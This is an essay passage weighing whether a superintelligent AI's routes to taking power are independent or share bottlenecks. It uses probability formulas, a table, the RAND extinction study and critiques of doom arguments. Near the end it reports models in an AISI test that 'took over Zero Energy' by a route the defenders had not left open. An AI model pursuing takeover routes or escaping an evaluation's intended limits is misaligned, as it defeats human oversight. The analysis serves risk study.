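*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that an AI's inventions may look familiar, because the same physics applies to everyone. An AI would still have to get energy from sources such as sunlight or nuclear fuel and move it to where it was needed. Similarly, AlphaZero rediscovered chess openings that people had played for hundreds of years. The essay also estimates that a grandmaster would reliably beat an AlphaZero that started without its queen, although this estimate is based on ratings, not actual games.

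A commenter replied that Go programs did find surprising openings, and that comparing tic-tac-toe, chess and Go suggests strategies get stranger as the number of options grows. This seems right for software and persuasion, which offer a great many options. But there are fewer sources of energy, and physicists understand them well. To the extent that an AI's methods look familiar, they will also require familiar work, such as mining ore and building power lines.

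### Many routes and shared bottlenecks

As in the dispute over nanotechnology, ruling out one route to power matters little if a superintelligence has enough others. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to have many, including some that nobody has thought of, and it needs only one that works. This is a good reply to critics of a single example if the routes are independent. If each of 20 such routes has a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Ruling out one route lowers it only to 86 percent.

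But the routes may share a bottleneck, in which case they all fail together if the AI can't get past it. Let *b* be the chance that it does, *p* each route's overall chance of working, and *n* the number of routes. If the routes are otherwise independent, then

chance that at least one works = *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*/*b*)ⁿ]

Each route in the table below still has a 10 percent chance of working:

| Number of routes | No shared bottleneck | 50 percent chance of passing it | 20 percent chance of passing it |
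|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 19% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 20% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 50% | 20% |

When every route must pass the same bottleneck, adding routes can't raise the chance that at least one works above the chance of passing the bottleneck. A shared bottleneck also makes each failure stronger evidence that the other routes will fail. With 20 routes and a 20 percent chance of passing, learning of one failure lowers the chance that any route works from 20 to 11 percent, and learning of three lowers it to 3 percent. If the routes were independent, three failures would lower it only from 88 to 83 percent.

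These figures assume that we don't know why the routes failed. A flaw specific to one route, such as a molecular tool that can't release its atoms, doesn't affect whether an AI could succeed by hacking.

Vermeer's study for RAND is a real example of shared bottlenecks. As he explained in Scientific American, an AI would need the same four capabilities to cause extinction by nuclear war, disease or climate change. If it had an independent 50 percent chance of acquiring each one, the chance of extinction could not exceed about 6 percent, and adding more threats that require the same four capabilities would not raise that limit. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could kill people with simple technology and take as long as it liked. This removes the need for special weapons, but the AI would still have to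 gain control.

In a fast takeoff, the most important bottleneck shared by hacking, persuasion and nanotechnology may be the AI's own ability. If AI remains weak at long plans, all three become less likely to succeed. Time could be another shared bottleneck, since an AI can't stop depending on people until it has built something to replace them.

Each route also has several uncertain steps. If a route has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, it works only 33 percent of the time. The chance is higher if the AI can recover from a failed step and try something else, but lower if one failure would alert people and make the remaining steps harder.

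### Whether anyone can test the claim

A claim that relies on unnamed routes is hard to test, because refuting every named route would still leave the unnamed ones. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu raise a similar objection in the title of their critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) objects that people mostly describe catastrophic AI risks vaguely, without the steps that would lead from today's systems to a catastrophe.

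Nielsen explains why detailed descriptions of routes to disaster are hard to get. A route that a person can describe in detail didn't take superhuman intelligence to find, and a convincing description of an easy route would be dangerous to publish. These are good reasons not to treat missing details as evidence of safety, but they don't make undescribed routes more likely to exist.

El Louadi argues that 60 years without an intelligence explosion should make people more skeptical, but for most of that time no machine was remotely capable of starting one. He was also writing in November 2025, a year before METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

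Researchers can already test part of the claim. The models that took over Zero Energy got in through a route that AISI had not left open on purpose. This is direct evidence that AI can find routes a defender did not plan for, at least in software, where attempts are quick and failures have minor consequences. Researchers could extend the test by asking experts to list every method they can think of for a task in logistics or materials science, then counting how often an AI succeeds with a method that isn't on the list.
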